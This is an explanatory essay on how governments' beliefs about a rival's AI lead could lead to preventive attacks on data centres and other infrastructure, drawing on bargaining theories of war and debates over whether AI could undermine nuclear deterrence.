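# How perceived AI leads affect the risk of conflict and attacks on critical infrastructure between states

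## What is a perceived AI lead, and what attacks could it provoke?

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and both have nuclear weapons. Many American politicians and technology executives describe the competition between the two countries as a race that one side will win. Since Thucydides, scholars of international politics have listed uneven growth between rival powers as a cause of war. Some now ask whether AI could produce an unusually sharp case, in which one government believes another is about to gain a permanent lead and attacks while it still can.

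A perceived AI lead is a government's belief, correct or not, that one state is ahead in AI. No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival to stop such a lead. Any judgement about the danger therefore rests on theory and on comparisons with other cases, and each comparison needs its own justification.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks, but definitions vary in how much they require. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AGI to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation,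 an American policy research institute, adds that the system must be able to improve itself and create new applications on its own, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

How people define AGI can change what they recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises about the day after AGI arrives. Participants' sense of how long Washington had to act depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage, the lasting benefit of reaching a capability before others, favoured a more aggressive response.

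Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might follow AGI slowly, leaving states time to adapt. The worry about a sudden lead comes from the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help engineers build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round of research. This loop may extend to designing and manufacturing chips. Such an explosion could widen a small head start. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

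A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on every rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers what would follow if the United States acquired AI that gave it this advantage well before anyone else, adds to the definition that the holder can keep its position indefinitely. How long rivals expect the advantage to last strongly affects the risk of attack, because a government can wait out five bad years but not permanent subordination.

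What would give a state that kind of power? Mueller, in a footnote to his chapter, collects four capabilities that advocates of AGI have claimed for it:

- military and cyber power against which other states could not protect themselves
- defences good enough to stop even a large nuclear strike
- economic growth fast enough to overturn the existing distribution of power
- tools of information control that could manipulate a rival's political system

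All four are hypothetical, and there are reasons to doubt that they would arrive together. CNAS notes that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and influence at a cost competitive with other ways of getting them, and could sometimes fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that anyone would get far enough ahead, partly because extra data and computing power may bring diminishing returns. The leading state would also have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a tolerable level. However, these doubts would restrain only a government that shares them.

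### Being ahead and being thought ahead

Governments can roughly count missiles and aircraft, but AI capabilities are much harder to measure. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of them as imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about which is stronger. Each may even think it would probably win a war, particularly if one has already suffered a cyber intrusion that it has not detected.

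There may also be no clear moment when a state gains a real lead. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold to AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable", and some authors already claim that AI has crossed it. Mueller's chapter concludes that the risk of attack depends less on the speed of progress than on what leaders believe about it.

A government might fear a breakthrough that its rival is nowhere near, or ignore a real one. Rendall and colleagues expect that policymakers without concrete evidence will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, in which case even a large lead would not provoke anyone.

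The kind of lead a state is thought to have also matters. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, follows earlier work at RAND in separating five contests: to develop AGI, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the global market for AI technology, to use AI for military and intelligence purposes, and to keep safety standards from collapsing during the competition. Computing power, meaning the stock of advanced chips and the data centres that house them, is an input to most of these, but a state could own more of it than any other and still use it poorly.

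A country can lead in one aspect of AI and trail in another. Mueller's chapter gives the example of a China that is content to let American firms reach AGI first, because it expects to copy the results and apply them better. Such a China would have little reason to go to war over an American lead in models, and an attack that interrupted American research would also delay the results it expects to copy.

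The kinds of lead also differ in how a rival could attack them. A rival can steal a model because it is information, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged in 2025 that existing cybersecurity could not prevent theft by states. Computing power sits in buildings, which an attacker can damage. Widespread economic adoption is probably the hardest to attack, because it consists of habits and software spread across thousands of firms.

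### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack comes from the belief that the rival is about to attack. Politicians often blur the two, and the United States did so officially in its 2002 National Security Strategy, which used "preemption" for both. *Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo and colleagues, 2006), a RAND study of such attacks, says that a pre-emptive attacker wants to strike first instead of second, while a preventive attacker wants to fight sooner instead of later.

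Suppose country A learns that country B will finish a huge AI project in two years and believes that B will be unassailable from then on. B's army is in barracks and B has threatened nobody. If A destroys the project now, that is a preventive attack. If A instead sees B fuelling its bombers, concludes that they will take off in the morning, and hits the airfields overnight, the attack is pre-emptive.

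Under international law, a truly pre-emptive attack counts as self-defence, but a preventive one usually does not. The two also require different intelligence. Before a pre-emptive attack, intelligence agencies need to know what the enemy intends to do in the coming days. Before a preventive one, they have to predict the enemy's strength and intentions years ahead, and with AI they would also have to predict how the technology will develop.

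Fear of a rival's AI lead is mainly a motive for preventive attack, but it can also contribute to preemptive attack. A state that suspects its rival has found a way to destroy its nuclear forces may become quick to attack in a crisis, even if the suspicion is false. *Striking First* treats preventive and preemptive attack as ends of a continuum for reasons like this.

### What there is to attack, and how

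Frontier AI, the most capable AI at any given time, depends on extensive physical infrastructure. A developer trains a model by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips in data centres, and then needs more data centres to run the finished model for users. The data centres need electricity, and the power and water projects that serve them have drawn local resentment. The chips are made in specialised plants. A large share of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, so the AI supply chain depends on a place where conflict was already a risk. Frontier AI also depends on the researchers and engineers who design the systems and the investors who fund them.

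Mueller's chapter lists all of these, along with the models themselves, as possible targets of a preventive attack. Power supplies and large data centres are also critical infrastructure, the systems on which a society depends, so an attack on them could do harm far outside the AI industry. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI as an instrument of national power, describes it as plausible that states will list rivals' data centres serving military AI as targets, as each side in the Cold War listed the other's airfields and missile silos.

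The means range from quiet to unmistakable:

- Espionage, which copies a rival's models or research. It can erase a lead without breaking anything, and it sits at the edge of the list because governments treat spying as ordinary competition.
- Information operations, for instance ones that stir up existing local opposition to data centres and the power lines that feed them.
- Cyberattack, which may spoil a model in training or disrupt the systems around it.
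- Interference with supply chains or with satellites.
- Pressure on people, from threats and bribes to assassination.
- Physical sabotage by agents, which in Mueller's phrase runs "from explosively overt to deeply subtle".
- Kinetic attack, the physical destruction of a site by missiles, bombs or drones.

A state can also threaten any of these attacks and hope it won't have to follow through. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for sole AI dominance, depends on such threats.

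The response to an attack depends largely on how destructive it is and how easily the victim can tell who did it. A state hit by a large missile strike would soon know who launched it, but it may not find out who was behind a cyberattack or an act of sabotage. This makes it harder to threaten retaliation for such attacks, and so makes them more tempting.

### Five links from belief to attack

A perceived lead does not by itself produce an attack. Several other things have to be true, or at least a government has to think they are:

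1. It believes that a state has, or will soon have, a lead in AI.
2. It believes that the lead will be decisive and lasting.
3. It believes that force can stop the lead, or delay it long enough to matter.
4. It believes that it can bear the cost, including retaliation, and that the cost of doing nothing is worse.
5. It attacks.

The chain describes a state that fears another state's lead. With small changes, it also fits a leading state that wants to keep its lead, since that state has to believe that force can hold other states back.

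All four beliefs are needed, and that combination is less likely than any one of them alone. If, for illustration, each belief had a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones were in place, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. Nobody has the data to estimate the real probabilities well, but the arithmetic explains how a writer can take AI very seriously and still think an attack unlikely.

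Critics have challenged each belief separately. On whether force would work, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to launch. On the risk of attacking, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that a government might do the same if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival country.

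That qualification shows that the links are not independent. The more permanent a government expects its subordination to be, the greater the losses it will accept to avoid it, and the lower the odds of success at which it will still act. Why the two sides could not strike a bargain instead is a separate question, and the answer depends on how hard it is for a rising state to commit to its future behavior.

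The choice of weapon also changes the chain. An attacker may think it could bear the consequences of a deniable cyberattack, but it is unclear whether one would stop a determined state's programme. A missile campaign would do more damage and be much more likely to start a war. An attacker needs a method that is strong enough to work and has consequences it can accept, and there may be no such method against a nuclear power. Attacks that would only delay a programme seem easier to imagine, if only because an attacker may think delay is worthwhile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states in an AGI race to consider both sabotage and kinetic attack.

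### Three motives, one target

Imagine that an explosion disables a power station which supplies a large data centre. At least three quite different stories fit the damage.

The attacker may have wanted to stop a leader, which is the case the five links describe most directly, or it may have been the leader itself. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) asks whether AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. If only one state had AGI, it might strike to keep its monopoly.

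The last possibility is that the attack had nothing to do with AI leadership. States at war attack power supplies to pressure a government, retaliate or weaken an economy. Mueller's chapter gives the example of a war over Taiwan, in which either side might attack the other's AI sector to coerce its opponent or reduce its military strength, without considering who led in AI.

The damage would look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs evidence about the decision to attack, such as what the attacking government believed about its rival's AI and what it expected the strike to achieve. Without that, a burnt-out data centre is evidence that states are able and willing to attack such sites, but it doesn't show whether fear of an AI lead would ever make them do it.

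## Why would expected decline lead a state to attack?

A government that expects to grow weaker seems to have a reason to fight early, but its rival, while still weak, has an equally good reason to avoid that fight and could offer concessions instead. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that any account of preventive war has to explain why the two sides can't agree on such concessions. Much of the writing on AI and war starts from this article.

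### The bargain that should exist

War kills people and costs money whoever wins, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on the settlement the war would have produced.

In Fearon's example, two parties are dividing $100. If they can't agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20). Any split that gives both more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31, is better for both than war.

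This holds for unequal rivals too. If one party had an 80 per cent chance of winning, fighting would be worth $60 to it and nothing to the other, so the weaker party should settle for a small share. Decline by itself should therefore leave the declining state with worse terms but should not cause a war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargains better than war exist even when the prize cannot be divided. However, nobody can force the winner to honour them. Fearon found indivisibility a logically sound explanation for war but a weak one in practice, because states can add payments, link one dispute to another or even draw lots. Lasting dominance over every rival sounds like an indivisible prize. A state that dominated others through AI could still share the wealth, but the others could not make it keep sharing.

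### Private information

Fearon's first answer to the puzzle is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and have reasons to mislead them. If both sides in the $100 example feel sure of winning, each values fighting at $80, so no split can satisfy both.

Rival states can't reliably settle disagreements about their relative strength by sharing information, because each gains from appearing strong and may lose an advantage by explaining why it is strong. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders understood the military balance much better than the Tsar's advisers did, and they were willing to compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. A secret cyber capability could create the same problem today,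 since showing it to a rival would help the rival defend against it.

People with the same information can also disagree because the world is complicated. Fearon treats this as a limit on rationality and suggests it may be the more important source of disagreement about relative power. He knew of no crisis in which leaders clearly lowered their estimate of their own chances because the other side stood firm.

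### Commitment problems

Fearon's other answer applies even if both sides know everything about each other. A rising state would promise not to exploit its future strength. But once it is stronger, it can get better terms by breaking the promise, and no court or police force has authority over states to prevent this. The declining state can foresee the problem. Fearon argues that this commitment problem underlies preventive war.

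In this account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an invasion and the rising state isn't unusually greedy or hostile. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of more Gulf oil would have given it a great deal of leverage over American policy. Similarly, a government could be confident that a rival with superintelligence would never attack it and still dread decades of trade terms and territorial settlements that it was too weak to refuse.

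### A worked example

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how large a decline has to be before it leads to war.

Suppose two states dispute a prize that yields an income of 1 a year forever. Both value next year's income at 0.9 times this year's (the discount factor), so the whole stream is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. If the declining state fights now, it wins with probability 0.5 and pays a one-time cost of 1. The winner keeps the prize permanently, so war now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the declining state.

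Now suppose it stays at peace. The most that the rising state can hand over this year is the whole year's income, which is 1. By next year the declining state's chance of winning a war has fallen by d. From then on, the rising state has to offer only as much as the other could get by fighting, which is 10 × (0.5 − d) − 1. Peace is thus worth at most:

1 + 0.9 × (10 × (0.5 − d) − 1) = 4.6 − 9d

The declining state fights if this is less than 4, which happens when d is greater than about 0.067. A drop in its chance of winning from 50 per cent to 43 per cent is enough to make it fight.

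If the fall is 0.05, the declining state's future share is worth 3.15 today, and the rising state can make up the difference by giving it 0.85 of this year's income. If the fall is 0.1, the future share is worth only 2.7. The rising state would have to give 1.3 this year, but this year's income is only 1. It could promise to give the rest later, but the declining state would have no reason to believe the promise.

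Both states would be better off if the rising state could commit to giving the declining state 0.45 a year forever. The declining state would have 4.5 instead of 4, and the rising state would keep 5.5, more than the 5 it could expect from even a costless war.

The declining state may also be unsure whether a shift is coming. Suppose it fears that its chance of winning will fall by 0.4, to 0.1, which would make fighting next year worth nothing. If it gives this fall a probability of q, and otherwise expects no change, peace is worth at most 4.6 − 3.6q. It fights once q is greater than about 0.17, so it may attack even though it thinks the shift will probably never happen.

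The same calculation with more expensive wars gives these results:

| One-time cost of war | Value of war now | Smallest certain fall that leads to war | Smallest probability of a 0.4 fall that leads to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.067 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.078 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.089 | 0.44 |
| 4 or more | 1 or less | none | none |

When the decline is certain, raising the cost of war at first makes little difference to whether the declining state attacks. War would cost just as much next year, so the higher cost also weakens the threat on which the state's future share depends. But once war costs 4, it is worth no more than taking this year's income and getting nothing afterwards, so no shift in power, however large, leads to war. In a 2025 chapter on AGI, Fearon considered whether nuclear weapons raise the cost beyond that point.

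That ceiling exists because the worst outcome of peace in the example is a share of zero. A government that expected something worse from subordination, such as its own overthrow, might accept greater losses.

The example also assumes that:

- both states agree on the chances of victory
- neither has a taste for gambling or a special dislike of it
- the rising state makes the offers and can't give away the sources of its new strength
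- a war settles the dispute for good

Peace can be easier to keep when the third assumption does not hold. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to give up part of its new power to avoid an attack. European states did something similar when they balanced their own gains by letting rivals take territory.

### How fast power shifts

Powell generalised the argument. In his account, war follows when the rising state's power, measured by what it could secure through war, grows by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting.

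The speed of the decline matters as well as its total size. In the worked example, a fall of 0.4 in the declining state's chance of winning leads to war if it happens in a single year. If the chance instead falls by 0.05 a year over eight years, the rising state can buy peace every year, starting with 0.85 of the first year's income and paying a little less each year after that. These theorists would therefore worry more about an intelligence explosion than about a lead built up through decades of faster economic growth, even if both led to the same final balance of power.

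Powell found the same mechanism behind pre-emptive war. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps talking gives that advantage to its rival, and power shifts suddenly. He also found it in disputes over sources of strength, such as a strategic mountain pass. A state may refuse a small concession because making it would leave the state too weak to refuse the next one. Advanced chips could be such a source of strength, since a state that gave some up would have less computing power to bargain with the following year.

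He also described how war can start without a shift in power. Deterring a rival requires spending on arms year after year, and a government may decide that one war to remove the threat would be cheaper. An open-ended AI race could create this temptation, although the war would have to remove the threat permanently.

The thresholds should not be taken as estimates of how real governments behave, because they are sensitive to the details of the model. In Powell's version of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by staying at peace. If war would also cost the rising state 1, having the declining state make the offers raises the threshold in the worked example from 0.067 to about 0.27. The threshold also depends on whether the cost of war is one-time or permanent. For very patient states, a one-time cost is trivial compared with an endless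 stream of income, so almost any shift leads to war. If war instead permanently destroys a fifth of the prize, Powell's condition requires a fall of more than 0.25.

### If an attack only buys time

For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that war permanently settles the dispute. A country that loses its data centres can build new ones, unless the attacker also conquers it or keeps attacking.

Suppose a strike by the declining state is certain to work but only postpones the shift, and lowers that state's payoff by 1. The state receives 0.4 a year while it is strong, which over time is worth the same as its option of war, and nothing after the shift. A delay of one year is then worth 0.36 today. Three years are worth 0.98, slightly less than the loss from striking, and four years are worth 1.24. So the strike is worthwhile only if the state expects it to delay the shift by about four years.

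In this version, attacks look better when the attacker loses less by carrying them out. If a covert operation meant a loss of only 0.2, a single year's delay would make up for it, provided that the operation stayed covert or the victim chose not to retaliate. Any delay would also be worth more to a state that could use the time to catch up.

### Shifts that a rival cannot see

Fearon and Powell mostly treat a shift in power as something that happens to states, for example through differences in economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in military power, so the threat of attack can deter a state from starting one. If everyone could see the investment perfectly, a state would know that its rival would strike before the investment made it stronger, so it wouldn't invest and there would be peace.

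A state that can hide its investment in a capability may try to finish it before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. This also endangers a state that has no programme, because it can't easily prove that it has none.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, military investment takes time to change the odds of victory, and the other state can attack during that time. In a reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, a scholar whose account of the 2003 Iraq War Debs and Monteiro had challenged identifies this lag as the model's key innovation. AI development has a similar lag, since a developer has to build data centres and train models before it can use them.

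*Peaceful Uncertainty* models governments that can't foresee power shifts, so they estimate them from past and present capabilities and keep revising their estimates. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in models where governments know which shifts are coming. The study also finds support for this result in data on power shifts and wars between states.

The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of uncertainty. A government that extrapolates from past capabilities will tend to underestimate a sudden jump and therefore have less reason to attack, while one that suspects a hidden programme may expect a jump that isn't coming. The historical test offers limited reassurance about AI because the jump people worry about would be faster than any in the data.

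Better information doesn't always calm a rival, which complicates the case for transparency. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939. As Hitler's aims became clearer to its leaders, they grew more certain that they would not give him what he wanted.

### Applying the theory to AI

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to superintelligence. He discusses private information by noting that analysts can estimate a rival's data centre capacity from satellite images and public sources, but find it much harder to tell from a distance which algorithms the data centres are running or how capable the resulting models are. This will get harder if developers keep their best models internal for longer. Spies inside the leading project could supply much of the missing information.

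In Debs and Monteiro's terms, AI investment is only partly visible. A government can see its rival build a huge data centre and grow suspicious, but it cannot tell from the building whether the computers inside will serve shoppers, design weapons or train the next generation of AI.

Delaney thinks the commitment problem is the more serious of the two. States usually keep their treaties partly because other states would punish them for cheating, for example by cutting off trade. A state with a decisive advantage could ignore such punishment, so its rivals would have little reason to trust any promise it made beforehand. He puts the chance that a state which developed superintelligence alone would then gain a decisive advantage at more than 50 per cent, and concludes that the case for attacking first could be strong. (Delaney calls such a war pre-emptive, but on the usual definitions it would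 be preventive.)

Two readers disagreed with the essay in their replies. One, who had looked into the question, put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 per cent, because destroying a rival's ability to retaliate is extremely hard and there are potential defences against weapons such as drone swarms. This reader also expected governments to be too sceptical about such an advantage to go to war over it. The other thought even superintelligence would look mostly like a harmless commercial product, and that its military uses would spread gradually, as those of computers did.

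All of these estimates are personal judgements, but the worked example shows that a state's decision to attack can depend on them. A decisive advantage would leave the declining state with no chance of winning, which in the example has the same effect as a fall of 0.4. If its government believes there is a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence would give its rival such an advantage, it attacks if it thinks the rival has more than about a one-in-three chance of reaching superintelligence alone within the year. If it puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 10 per cent, it doesn't attack even if it is certain that the rival will reach superintelligence alone in that time.

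Those results assume that war costs only 1. At a cost of 3, a government that accepts the 50 per cent figure would need to be about 89 per cent sure of the rival's success. Burdette and Demelash, who apply the theory of preventive war to AGI in more detail, judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

A leading state that wants to avoid an attack only has to convince its rivals that disaster is unlikely enough for peace to remain their better option, which doesn't require their complete trust. *Demonstrating Restraint* similarly argues that the United States would find it very difficult to reassure rivals who were confident that it would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use that advantage against them, but that reassurance could work well on rivals who were unsure.

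## Could an AI lead overcome nuclear deterrence?

A state with a secure second-strike capability can retaliate with nuclear weapons even after a nuclear attack on its own forces. A rival that overtakes it in almost every other respect might still not dare to invade it. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) treat the question of whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence as the central issue in the AGI race, more important than who develops AGI first.

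North Korea shows how much protection a small nuclear arsenal can give. It has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7 per cent of America's, and its economy is tiny compared with either. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have needed a powerful ally to hold off a determined great power. Fearon argues in his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues that North Korea's weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they haven't helped it make North Korea give up its nuclear programme.

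Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival much better than its influence abroad. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. By the same logic, Goldstein and Salib expect that if the United States lost the AGI race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory but probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A state with AGI might start and win more proxy wars without much raising the risk of all-out nuclear war.

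A rival's AI lead would be a serious loss for the government that is behind, but well short of permanent subordination. That government's case for a preventive attack becomes much stronger if the lead would also neutralise its nuclear arsenal.

### How AI might weaken deterrence

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND told a US Senate committee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. His example was a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. A weapon that prevented nuclear retaliation would have to do a good deal more. Writers on the subject have suggested several ways in which AI might help:

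- It could find the weapons. Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive by hiding, and AI might combine data from many sensors quickly enough to track them. According to Goldstein and Salib, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI to locate a rival's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones.
- It could disable the systems that carry launch orders, through cyberattack or, as *Against racing to AGI* suggests, through autonomous weapons that strike command centres very quickly.
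- It could improve missile defence. A first strike would not have to be perfect if the attacker could shoot down the few missiles that survived it.
- It could make one state so rich that its rival could no longer keep up.

North Korea's survival suggests that wealth alone would not overcome nuclear deterrence. A richer state would have to use its money to develop effective ways of finding its rival's weapons, disabling its command systems or stopping its missiles.

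### Fearon's case against a disarming strike

Fearon argues that an AI leader could escape nuclear deterrence only by destroying a rival's nuclear forces in a single attack or by stopping nearly every weapon the rival could deliver. He thinks both are unlikely.

He first points to the complexity of such an attack. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time, and thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right. If the victim has 100 separately hidden weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the attacker would destroy all 100 only about 37 per cent of the time. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.99 per cent chance against each weapon.

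The attacker would also have to know that its estimates were right. It can test a sensor or a missile separately, but it can't rehearse the whole attack against the real enemy. Simulations rest on assumptions about how the enemy's forces behave, and Fearon points out that even if AI improved the simulations, it would be very hard to tell that it had. The assumption that weapons fail independently is equally hard to check, since one undiscovered software fault could make hundreds of them fail together.

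The defender can make the task harder, often cheaply. It can build decoys and disconnect its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks (air-gapping). It can also move its forces at random, for example by tossing a coin, which no computer can predict without detailed information about the toss. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of enemy navies. Edward Geist, in a 2023 book that Fearon cites, argues that no computer could combine all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike.

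The remaining uncertainty matters so much because a few surviving warheads could destroy several of the attacker's cities. Fearon can think of few circumstances in which leaders would find that risk worth taking. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) similarly finds it almost impossible to imagine rational policymakers attempting a disarming strike, since a single successful retaliation could be intolerable.

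A cyberattack on command systems would probably have only temporary effects, so the attacker would still have to find and destroy the weapons, or overthrow the government, before its victim regained control.

Fearon considers near-perfect missile defence even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. An opponent can add decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Russia appears to have developed Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, partly because it was worried about American missile defence.

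The argument applies to states whose nuclear forces are well prepared to survive an attack, and applies less to a state with a small arsenal kept in a few known places. Fearon also admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a rival's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five biggest problems. He objects to such scenarios because people can't discuss policy sensibly if they may credit AI with any power that physics allows.

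### Would AI bring easy victories in conventional war?

A state might hope to use its AI lead without targeting its rival's nuclear weapons. Weisiger doubts that even this would bring the quick victories some people expect. Armies learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If they had realised sooner, they could have cut off the German army. Weisiger thinks AGI might identify the plan with the best odds but could not remove the risk of failure.

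Speed would not necessarily be decisive either. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming and simple netting. Any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes an obvious target, so the benefit depends on how fast factories can replace it. The winner of a battle must also still achieve its political goals. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq despite its military strength.

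Fearon is somewhat less dismissive. He guesses that AI would favour defenders overall, because attacking troops have to expose themselves as they advance. But he thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that a one-sided advantage in cyberwar could greatly help an attacker, at least for a while. A government could therefore have good reason to fear losing a regional war to a rival with better AI, even if it had little reason to fear for its survival.

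### Cheap weapons and slow countermeasures

Goldstein and Salib are less confident than Fearon that deterrence will hold. They see reasons for optimism: nuclear weapons are a fairly primitive technology, the United States does not connect them to a network, and seawater limits how far useful signals from a submarine can travel. But they think advanced AI might find a way into the systems that transmit launch orders.

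Cheap countermeasures help the defender only while they cost less than the weapons that defeat them. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could reverse this cost advantage. He says the main obstacle to a disarming strike has been the enormous cost of the satellites, missiles and interceptors it would need. In his example of the current balance, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so a state can add missiles much more cheaply than its rival can add interceptors. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, mostly by automating intellectual work, while a rival without such AI would still pay the old prices.

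Pimpale's own figures suggest that the balance might not reverse so easily. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor's price down to $1 million, the same as the missile's. The $100,000 interceptor he uses to describe the reversal would require a hundredfold cut.

Pimpale also examines the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research, development and administration make up roughly 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of a tenfold cut would have to come from components and manufacturing. He gives reasons to expect savings there. For example, a device that satellites use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

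Lower prices also wouldn't solve Fearon's testing problem. An attacker could improve its chances by assigning more sensors and missiles to each target, but extra copies of a system would have the same undiscovered faults.

Time may be the defender's more serious problem. Builders formally began work on the first of the US Navy's Columbia-class submarines in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). If AI greatly speeds up research, a rival might find a way to defeat these submarines before the first one enters service. A forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, concludes that nuclear arsenals probably only give states without comparable AI more time.

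However, the attacker needs time too. Fearon notes that there is almost always a delay between an idea and a working weapon, because people or robots have to produce the equipment and practise using it. A rival would probably notice the launch of a huge number of new satellites and interceptors, and could start to respond before they were ready.

The quick responses tend to be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States, where only the president can order a nuclear launch, might give others that power in case AI-enabled drones assassinated the president. Other countries might build "dead hand" systems that launch automatically. Both would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Russia has reportedly kept a semi-automated Soviet system called Perimeter, and North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered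 its nuclear command system, as Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts.

The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states are more likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces when they are less confident in their second-strike capability. An AI lead could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it never made a disarming strike possible.

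The state that is behind could also try to remove the lead through sabotage or attack. Pimpale expects this to work only if the state acts early, before its rival has trained sufficiently capable AI. A government that agreed would have to decide whether to act while its own deterrent still worked and the evidence of danger was still weak.

### When a weapon only has to seem possible

Fearon's argument gives the leading state good reasons not to attempt a disarming strike, but it may not reassure the state that is behind. An attacker needs to be almost certain that its strike would work, but its potential victim cannot see the attacker's plans or private assessments, and so may fear that the attacker has become certain even if it has not.

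The collection's editors draw on Mueller's distinction between strategic reality and what leaders believe. They warn that fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if the strike is "a technical fantasy". Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike, and he agrees that better first-strike capabilities could make that fear worse.

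A 2018 RAND paper by Geist and Lohn, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, reported on three workshops in 2017 at which nuclear and AI specialists considered the period up to 2040. At one of them, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could enable a state to track and target its rival's retaliatory forces. A group that included a prominent AI researcher disagreed, arguing that states could fool the other side's machine-learning systems with misleading inputs.

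Geist and Lohn concluded that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". They added that a nearly effective system might be even more dangerous than a working one, presumably because the rival would still have time to act against it. Their most striking example of a rival's reaction was the Russian torpedo later named Poseidon. The torpedo is evidence that a state's fear for its deterrent can change what it builds, but Russia did not attack the United States out of that fear.

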